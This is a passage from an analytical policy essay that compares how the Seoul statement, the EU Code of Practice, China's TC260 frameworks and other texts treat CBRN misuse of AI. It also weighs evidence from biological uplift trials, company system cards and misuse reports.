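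The Seoul ministers excluded state programmes by referring to "non-state actors", perhaps because they did not want to describe governments as the danger in a statement that governments were signing. The Code refers to "malicious actors". This seems deliberate, because Samwald and colleagues had a narrower term available and did not use it for CBRN. Their rules on protecting models from theft define "non-state external threats" as roughly equivalent to ten experienced hackers with a budget of up to €1 million.

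The texts differ most clearly on laboratory accidents. The Code lists accidents together with attacks, but readers are meant to resolve doubts about the list by considering how probable and severe the harm is, so an accident that infected one technician would probably not count. The European Commission's copy of recital 110 mentions "major accidents" separately from CBRN, in an earlier sentence. TC260's first version includes a risk of AI errors that threaten users' safety, which would fit a laboratory accident better than its item on weapons. Ministers at the AI Seoul Summit mentioned accidents only as a danger that AI might help protect people from.

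Which texts apply also depends on the weapon. If the novice wanted to build a bomb that scatters radioactive material, only the two EU texts would clearly cover him. If he wanted a missile, both Chinese versions would apply, while the Seoul statement would cover the missile only as a means of delivering a chemical or biological weapon. The Code's definition of CBRN risk doesn't mention missiles, but its separate list of dangerous capabilities adds "other such weapon acquisition or proliferation capabilities" to CBRN, so a provider would have some reason to consider missiles.

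### Similar words and different rules

Governments can also use the same words for different things. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) measured which words tend to appear within 15 words of each other in official AI texts from the EU, the United States and China. The word most closely associated with safety was "health" in the EU texts, "robustness" in the American texts and "stability" in the Chinese texts. Guo and Zhang concluded that the three governments use a shared vocabulary to regulate different things: a product that needs certification in the EU, a system to improve in the United States, and part of the social order in China.

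This argument is less convincing for weapons than for safety in general, because "safety" can mean many things, while a nerve agent is the same substance in Brussels and Beijing. The governments differ more in what they ask developers to do about the risk. The EU Code requires tests and a decision about acceptable risk, while the Chinese framework recommends removing sensitive data and tracing how people use a system. None of the terms that Guo and Zhang list as most central to the three sets of texts concerns weapons, so weapons seem to be a small part of each government's approach to AI.

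A larger comparison, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), found a similar gap between what governments address and what they require. It covered 19 countries and the EU, leaving out the United States and China, and looked for provisions in four areas: risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three areas, but only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law. The study found no binding duty on developers to evaluate their models outside the EU. It counted South Korea's duty to assess risks under risk assessment instead.

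Schwab and colleagues also found that prohibitions concern what people do with a system almost four times as often as what the system can do. A law about use might punish someone who plans a poisoning with a chatbot, whereas a rule about uplift requires assessing how much the chatbot could help before anyone tries. Because the Seoul statement and the Code address what a system can do, they are more unusual than a list of governments concerned about misuse would suggest.

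### What similarity can show

Policies can spread because governments learn from each other, compete, put pressure on each other or come to share norms through professional networks. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026), a study of the public lists that governments keep of their own AI systems, summarises these mechanisms. It cautions that similar documents may result from similar problems or a limited vocabulary. It treats closeness in time and place as a sign that a policy may have spread, but not as a test of which mechanism spread it.

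Both cautions apply to CBRN. Governments may have named the same weapons because they faced the same danger, and security officials already had an acronym for it. But a shared danger can't explain why the G7 code and recital 110 are missing the same comma. A good explanation also has to account for Japan, Canada and Australia, which face much the same danger but left these weapons out of their main domestic texts on AI.

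U.S. pressure is a poor explanation for why chemical and biological misuse stayed on the lists. After President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, the EU still put CBRN first on the list in the Code it finished six months later, and China expanded its passage on weapons that September.

### Copying

Copying is the best-documented explanation for the resemblance. The EU code repeats mistakes from the G7 code, which shows that its drafters worked from that text. China's first version was very probably based on the American executive order, judging by its sequence and wording.

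The English text of that version came from TC260 itself, according to a disclaimer in a copy published by a European standards project, so an outside translator did not introduce the American phrases. The committee's own translator might still have introduced them, in which case the Chinese original would draw less on the order than the English suggests.

Chinese institutions have been open about studying foreign work. In December 2024 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology's *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a report on managing AI risks, said it had drawn widely on international initiatives, other economies' efforts and industry practice. It also found that views of AI risk were converging worldwide. The report came out three months after TC260's first version, so it can't have been a source for that version, but it suggests that such borrowing was normal.

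The evidence for version 2.0 is weaker. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* translates the official announcement, which describes the release as following "global trends in AI development". Jiang quotes a commentary in which Hong Yanqing described China as "further aligning with international norms", but Hong's examples were about labelling and detecting AI-generated content. Sheehan and Singer think the framework was mainly for a domestic audience. China released it during its national cybersecurity week instead of waiting for the UN General Assembly a week later, and the contributors included Alibaba and Huawei as well as official bodies. If they are right, the drafters kept the weapons item because they thought Chinese regulators and companies needed it, wherever it came from.

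The most open example of copying comes from METR, a non-government organization. METR says its template for a company safety framework draws first on the EU Code and second on its own comparison of existing company policies. The Code's drafters had considered what companies already tested for, so a company that adopted the template would get a list that companies had helped to shape through a regulator.

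Copying still doesn't explain why drafters kept some items and not others. Canada could have copied the weapons item into its voluntary code but didn't. The EU AI Act's drafters copied the items on both bias and CBRN into recital 110, but of these two, the Code's drafters made only CBRN mandatory.

### Treaties

Treaties may have made chemical and biological weapons an easy subject to agree on. Most governments had already promised not to develop them, so ministers could sign a statement on them without accepting a new principle. Disinformation would have been harder to agree on because it raises the question of who decides what is false.

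The Seoul statement is direct evidence for this, because the ministers cited the treaties in the same paragraph. The Chinese evidence is less direct. Version 2.0 refers to "existing control regimes", and both versions group missiles with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, as China's export controls do.

But the ministers also cited international human rights law in that paragraph and did not name discrimination as a severe risk, so a treaty on a subject was evidently not enough to put it on the list. Japan, Canada, Australia and South Korea all belong to the chemical and biological weapons conventions, yet their domestic AI texts either don't mention these weapons or do so only indirectly. The conventions are mainly about deliberate acts, so they also don't explain why the Code refers to accidents.

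So the treaties probably made it easy to include weapons once someone had proposed them. They explain the Seoul statement better than they explain the Code.

### Shared experts

Some people worked on more than one of the documents. Bengio, who chaired a working group on the Code, also chaired the International AI Safety Report. Daniel Privitera, a vice-chair of that working group, was the report's lead writer. Schaake, another of the Code's chairs, had served on the UN advisory body on AI. In December 2024, the Code's chairs used four international texts to judge whether a risk had enough recognition, and two of them came from the report project and the UN body.

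Bengio's group was also linked to the UK's AI Safety Institute, which its other vice-chair, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had helped to set up as a government adviser. In their statement on the Safety and Security chapter, the chairs and vice-chairs openly described themselves as independent experts with experience in "industry, academia, and policymaking".

The experts could have carried ideas between bodies through these connections, but the connections don't show that anyone did so with CBRN, or that a different group would have left it out. The Commission named the 13 experts, who came from the EU, the United States and Canada, on 30 September 2024 (Kroet, 2024). By then, CBRN had been in the draft of recital 110 for at least eight months, and the G7 had adopted it almost a year earlier. The overlap can help explain the Code, but the experts' work on it can't have caused the earlier texts.

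The Seoul ministers knew of the same scientific work, since they noted the publication of the interim International AI Safety Report and looked forward to the final version. But their sentence on weapons resembles arms-control language more than what a computer scientist would be likely to write.

More links have formed since then. Bengio now co-chairs the UN's 40-member scientific panel on AI with the journalist Maria Ressa, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*. Measure 2.1 of the Code also requires providers to take into account relevant information from bodies that the AI Office endorses for this purpose, and the drafters gave the international network of AI safety institutes as an example. If the network agreed on a new way to classify biological risks, it could reach companies through the AI Office without any change to the Code.

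Experts who are in contact with each other do not always produce the same list. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) names people from Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tsinghua University, Huawei, Microsoft, Meta, South Korea's AI Safety Institute and the International AI Safety Report, but it has no separate section on weapons misuse. The Tsinghua report on misuse by non-state actors, by Lu and colleagues, includes an essay whose title refers to differences in how people understand the risk.

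### Tests that already existed

A regulator can more easily require a test that someone has already built. The Code's chairs took this into account in their December draft. This favored CBRN risks, because Anthropic and OpenAI already had plans to test for them.

Governments also created some of this advantage. President Biden's October 2023 order, published on GovInfo, gave the Department of Energy 270 days to plan tools for evaluating whether AI could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats, among others. The department was to use "existing solutions" where it could and to consult AI laboratories. Some methods evidently existed by then, but the American government named the risk before it had all the tests it wanted.

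The governments in Seoul then planned to share evaluation datasets through their safety institutes. Sharing gives countries a reason to use the same categories, because a British test on chemical weapons is of little use to a Japanese institute that classifies risks differently. We can only guess whether this influenced any later text. The first joint test by the institutes' network did not cover weapons.

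The existence of tests probably helped CBRN stay on the list, but it can't have determined the whole list. Researchers had been measuring bias in language models for years, yet the Code's drafters removed discrimination from the mandatory list and kept loss of control, which is much harder to test for. The Code also lists all four CBRN domains together, although companies had put more work into biology than into radiological weapons.

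### Companies that operate everywhere

A company that sells the same model in many countries has reason to prefer one list of risks, because it can then run a biology test once and give the results to every regulator that asks. In a related process that scholars call the Brussels effect, companies apply EU rules worldwide because keeping a separate version for Europe would cost more.

Schwab and colleagues summarise a disagreement about whether this happens with AI. Christoph (2026) argues that it usually won't. To comply with the EU's data protection law, companies had to rebuild the systems that store and process personal data, and keeping a weaker system for other markets would then have saved them nothing. With AI, a company can sell the same model everywhere and prepare the extra documents only for Europe. Christoph makes an exception for the most advanced models, where the EU might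 require changes to the model itself. Iradukunda (2025) argues that the Code already applies to the model itself, so the cost of making a different model for each market makes the Code a global baseline for the companies that sign.

Whether a company can limit a CBRN safeguard to one region depends on the safeguard. It could filter biology questions more strictly for European users than for others, but it could not remove virology papers from the training data for Europe alone without training a second model. Testing falls in between, because the results apply to the model wherever people use it, but the company can choose which regulators see them.

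Outside organisations already treat the European list as a general standard. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) places the Code's requirements next to the safety practices of eight companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, although neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba is on the Commission's list of signatories. A company that covers the Code's risks can therefore get a good grade more easily, even if it has no plans to sign.

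None of this shows that companies persuaded governments to choose the same risks. Anthropic and OpenAI put CBRN in their frameworks in 2023, long before the EU Code existed, so, judging by their interests, they may have welcomed rules that matched what they were already doing. But their behaviour since then suggests that they can tolerate differences between the lists. Of the four CBRN domains, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still tracks only chemical and biological risks, although the company's separate document for regulators covers all four.

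## Does the evidence justify giving this risk priority?

The evidence supports testing whether AI models can help with biological weapons. The evidence is thinner for chemical weapons, and there is almost no public evidence for radiological and nuclear ones. Models now outperform specialists on many written biology tests. In the largest laboratory trial, however, novices with access to such models completed the main tasks no more often than novices who had only the internet. The trial used models from mid-2025, and nobody seems to have published a comparable one with newer models.

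### What was known when the texts were written

The first sizeable experiments on this risk came out about a week apart in January 2024. By the end of that month, chemical and biological weapons were already on the White House and G7 lists and in the draft of recital 110 of the EU AI Act, so policymakers were responding to a risk that nobody had yet measured.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study from the American research organisation RAND, tested whether chatbots helped small teams plan a biological attack. There were 15 teams of three people, according to Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. All of them could use the internet, and some could also use one of two chatbots. The teams with chatbots did not produce significantly better plans. RAND concluded that the models did not increase the risk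 of an attack by a non-state actor. Walsh thought this might be an overstatement, because the researchers had looked only at plans. The chatbots also sometimes refused to answer, so the study partly measured how well their safeguards worked.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a similar experiment with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Some had only the internet, while others also had a research version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards. GPT-4 raised the biologists' accuracy scores by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and considered it too small to be conclusive.

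Two early pilots tested laboratory work rather than planning. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes one that Anthropic ran with eight people in 2024. It found no uplift, but the tasks were fairly basic and the people without a model also did surprisingly well. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot with ten employees of the US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory, none of whom had worked in a biology laboratory before. The group with an AI model did slightly better in some respects, but the difference was not statistically significant, which was almost inevitable with only ten people.

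When ministers in Seoul named chemical and biological weapons as a severe risk in May 2024, the two main public experiments had found little or no effect, and neither covered chemistry. The ministers could have defended their choice as a forecast about better models, since the experiments did not show that existing models posed a severe risk.

### The laboratory trial of 2025

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. From June to August 2025, they worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Seventy-seven were randomly assigned to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet. The developers' filters for dangerous content were switched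 off.

Participants received safety training but no instruction in the five tasks, which together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of the tasks formed the core series of steps. The staff judging the results did not know which group had produced each sample, and the researchers had registered their main measure of success in advance.

| Result | With AI models | Internet only |
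|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Core sequence, as outside forecasters predicted | 27% | 12% |
| Core sequence, as the researchers assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |

The groups differed by only one person in the core sequence, so the result doesn't show which group was better. Forecasters had expected the models to more than double the success rate. They had also expected far more novices to succeed without a model. Because so few participants in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

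Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results from all five tasks in an unplanned statistical analysis. They estimated that AI assistance multiplies the success rate at a typical task of this kind by 1.42. If 20 in 100 novices would complete a task with the internet alone, about 28 would complete it with a model's help. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, or from about 15 novices to about 52. The data are thus compatible with AI assistance slightly reducing novices' success rate or more than doubling it.

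Active Site ran the trial, and its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, concludes with some confidence that there was no large effect. This is reasonable if "large" means tripling a novice's chances at a typical task. But the companies' thresholds refer to "significant" or "meaningful" help without quantifying either term, so the finding does not settle whether the help would meet them.

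The models did help with partial progress. Participants who had them got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored and finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner. But both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold an instrument. Heavy users of the models did no better at growing cells than light users.

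The trial also left out much of what an attacker would have to do. Participants were given a fully equipped laboratory and chose from materials already in stock. They did not have to buy anything, avoid attention or combine the separate tasks into one project. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether a model would help with these steps, which may be the hardest.

### What the trial shows about newer models

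Results like these go out of date quickly. One of the trial's organisers wrote in a METR post (2026) that four new leading models came out while the trial was running. Hong and colleagues warned against using their figures to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a fourth colleague, from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis that gives a more specific reason for caution. They compared participants' conversations with the models to their laboratory notebooks, concentrating on a choice that participants could make entirely on a computer, before any hands-on work. Of the 60 people in the AI group who reached this choice, the original analysis had counted 56 as choosing correctly. The notebooks showed that only 29 had gone on to use an approach that could have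 worked.

Twelve of those 29 succeeded in the laboratory, a rate of 41%, compared with 21% if all 56 are assumed to have chosen correctly. Poor laboratory skill therefore explains less of the failure than the original figures suggested, and bad advice explains more. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded requests better.

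This makes greater uplift from newer models plausible but doesn't measure it. The researchers acknowledge that someone who received correct advice at this stage might still have failed at the next. Measuring that uplift would require repeating the trial with people and current models. METR puts the cost of the original at $1.9 million and regards a shortage of skilled staff as the bigger obstacle. It recommends running such trials about twice a year.

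Another limit is how well people use the models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with models were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices without them. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the models scored higher on their own than when novices used them, so the novices were not making full use of the models' abilities. A more capable model would not necessarily fix this, although one that asked its user better questions might.

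### What developers and governments have reported

The companies began treating their models as potentially dangerous before the trial started or while it was running. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter "level 3" protections. OpenAI rated ChatGPT Agent "high" for biology and chemistry that July and later gave a version of GPT-5 the same rating. Google DeepMind reported that one of its Gemini models had set off an early warning for chemical and biological risk.

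The companies made these decisions without proof that a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic said it "could no longer confidently rule out" that Opus 4 would help people with a basic scientific education to develop such weapons, and OpenAI acknowledged that it lacked definitive evidence. The companies had in effect reversed the burden of proof. Their earlier models had scored below experts on biology tests, which was a fairly good reason to think those models harmless. Later models scored above experts. METR notes that OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The tests could then no longer be used to show that a model was harmless, though they could not prove that it was dangerous either.

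Anthropic's best evidence came from an exercise in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Biodefence experts graded the plans. Participants who could use Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans contained fewer critical errors. The company called such exercises "imperfect proxies", since a written plan doesn't test access to materials, practical skill or persistence.

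Later models seem to help trained scientists too. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report published with the model, describes a trial with 33 people. Biologists with doctorates scored 64% with a model and 37% with the internet alone, though experts judged none of the plans fully workable. In the June 2026 system card for its next models, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concluded that the model had not reached the company's threshold for novel weapons.

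Outsiders have checked few of these findings. Anthropic gives the American and British testing institutes access to its models before release, but it designed the planning trials and reported the results itself. Active Site's trial, which used blind judging and registered methods, is more independent. But Anthropic co-sponsored it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that had a representative on the trial's advisory board. Hong and colleagues report that the funders gave advice but had no authority over the design.

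The closest thing to government confirmation comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. The institute tested this in a real laboratory, and also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI's help.

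These findings are compatible with the trial in Massachusetts. Someone who can write a workable plan may not be able to carry it out. When some novices succeed with a model, that doesn't show they needed it, since five people in Hong and colleagues' internet group completed the whole core sequence without one.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, published shortly before the trial's results, said that controlled studies and new tests suggested substantially more help from AI than from the internet alone, but that larger studies were needed to confirm this. It described the evidence of real-world uplift as mixed and likely to stay incomplete, because a realistic experiment with weapons could break the law or a treaty, so researchers use harmless substitutes, and because governments and companies keep some results secret.

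In November 2026 the British government set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, partly to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* puts the government's funding at £100 million, with up to £200 million more in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab could produce the independent tests that are missing, but it will depend partly on companies whose models it may have to criticise.

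### What the misuse reports add

Companies can also look for attempted misuse by their own customers. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted several attempts that year to use its models for research that might have helped someone develop biological weapons. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, the company described five cases in a 154-page report and banned accounts. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* notes that the company did not name the researchers or institutions.

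The cases suggest that people with relevant skills are asking chatbots about dangerous biology. Outsiders can't tell whether those people meant harm, because vaccine research and weapons research can begin with the same question. We also don't know whether the answers would have made a difference.

Some of the requests appear to have come from state laboratories, according to Enikos, a Greek news site that summarised a New York Times analysis. If so, these cases fall outside the sentence on non-state actors in the Seoul ministers' statement, and the people making the requests were unlike the novices the largest trial was designed to study.

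There is even less evidence for more dramatic scenarios. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has ever started a biological weapons project on its own, obtained materials for one or released a pathogen.

### Skill and materials

Sceptics have long argued that information is the easiest barrier to overcome, and that a chatbot does little to help people obtain equipment and materials or gain tacit knowledge. On this view, even a model that answers every virology question correctly doesn't make its user skilled at laboratory work.

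The trial partly supports this argument. Novices who had models with expert-level scores mostly failed, as did the novices without them. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, thinks today's chatbots have a relatively limited net effect on biological risk, according to Enikos. MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition reports that quite a few scientists think existing precautions are sufficient.

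Some biosecurity researchers counter that the barriers to biological misuse are falling for reasons other than AI. Anthropic points to cheaper synthetic DNA, standard kits and easily available laboratory equipment. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard University, finds that physical bottlenecks still matter but are weakening. If so, the same advice from a model will become more dangerous over time, even if models stop improving.

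The other reply is that the skills are less specialized than people suppose. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, by Jia, Bostock, Mak and their colleagues at SecureBio, argues that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so relying on people's lack of experience is a poor security strategy. The argument is based on their combined laboratory experience of about 60 years, not on an experiment.

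The trial's results for people without AI partly support them. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected novices to find hard. Yet fewer than 7% of that group completed the core sequence, even with a laboratory and all the materials provided. Lack of skill seems to stop most people, but not everyone. How reassuring that is depends on how many people try, which can't be learned from the trial.

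Most of the disagreement is about novices, but experts may matter more. A trained microbiologist can recognise a model's mistakes and knows what to ask next. In OpenAI's 2024 study, biologists gained more from GPT-4 than students did, although neither gain was conclusive. No public laboratory trial appears to have measured uplift for experts. METR expects such trials to be substantially harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at novel research is harder to define.

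### Four kinds of weapon, unequal evidence

All the trials described above concern biology, but the EU Code, recital 110 and the two American state laws group all four CBRN domains together.

Evaluators have paid less attention to chemical risks than to biological ones, according to the International AI Safety Report. In the best-known demonstration of chemical risk, researchers took an AI system for discovering medicines, made it look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, and obtained 40,000 candidates in six hours, as MIT Technology Review recounts. This shows that a specialised model can design poisons on a computer, but not that a person could make them or that a general-purpose model, such as a chatbot, would help.

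For radiological and nuclear weapons, the public record contains company policies and some knowledge tests but no comparable trial of uplift. Secrecy and the difficulty of obtaining nuclear material partly explain this. The Seoul ministers named only chemical and biological weapons, so they stayed closer to the available evidence than the drafters of the Code did, whatever their reasons.

A defender of the full list could reply that including all four risks adds little work, because a provider that finds no sign of nuclear uplift can say so briefly. This is fair as long as companies put more effort into the risks with stronger evidence. It would be a poor use of scarce experts to require a company to test for radiological uplift as thoroughly as for help with a virus merely because both fall under the term CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear).

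Most of the texts that give CBRN misuse priority are about general-purpose models, but part of the danger they describe may lie in biological models, which they barely cover. Experts who spoke to the New York Times worried less about today's chatbots than about models trained directly on DNA and other biological data, according to Enikos. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute have used such models to design complete genomes, and 16 of the designs became working viruses that infect bacteria, Hindustan Times reports. One survey cited in the International AI Safety Report found any safeguards in only 3% of 375 biological AI tools.

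### Does severe harm justify acting before proof?

The usual answer to these doubts is that waiting for proof would be reckless because a pathogen could spread far beyond its first victims. Anthropic describes AI-assisted biological attacks as a "low-probability/high-impact" danger and admits that its staff disagree about how large the danger is.

A calculation with invented numbers shows this argument's strength and weakness. If the chance of an attack that kills a million people were one in 10,000 each year, the expected toll would be 100 deaths a year. If models raised that chance in the same proportion as they raised success at a typical task in the trial, the expected toll would be 142. Forty-two extra deaths a year would justify considerable effort to make models safer. But the trial's interval is consistent with an expected toll anywhere from 74 to 262, and nothing shows that success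 at one laboratory task translates into attacks at the same rate. The result also depends on the initial probability of an attack, which nobody knows.

Without some limit, the argument from severity would give priority to any disaster someone could imagine. It is more persuasive when an AI model could plausibly contribute to the disaster and there is some sign that it is starting to. Biological misuse now meets that standard, mainly because of the planning trials, the British institute's findings and the partial progress of novices in the laboratory. Radiological misuse hardly meets it, and the argument from severity is also weaker there because the harm from a radiological bomb can't spread from person to person as an infection can.

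The amount of evidence needed also depends on what giving the risk priority involves. Naming a risk takes almost no effort. Testing is affordable, and METR estimates that the eight-week trial cost less than one of the standard sets of biology questions. Filters that block dangerous answers have a larger downside, because they also block some legitimate scientists, and withholding a useful model has a larger one still. The present evidence easily justifies testing for biological uplift and gives reasonable support to filters on the most capable models. To justify withholding a model altogether, a developer should have evidence about that model, including how well its safeguards work.

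METR argues that developers should nevertheless build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good filters take months to develop. Companies can use that time to reduce the number of harmless questions their filters block. This is sensible, but the same reasoning could keep a safeguard in place indefinitely if nobody decides what evidence would justify relaxing it. METR suggests that companies think in advance about which results should lead them to act.

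Precaution matters most when a release can't be reversed. If a company runs a model on its own servers and a later trial shows it is more dangerous than expected, the company can strengthen the filters for everyone that day. Once people have downloaded a model, neither its developer nor the European Commission can recover every copy, so downloadable models have to be tested before release.
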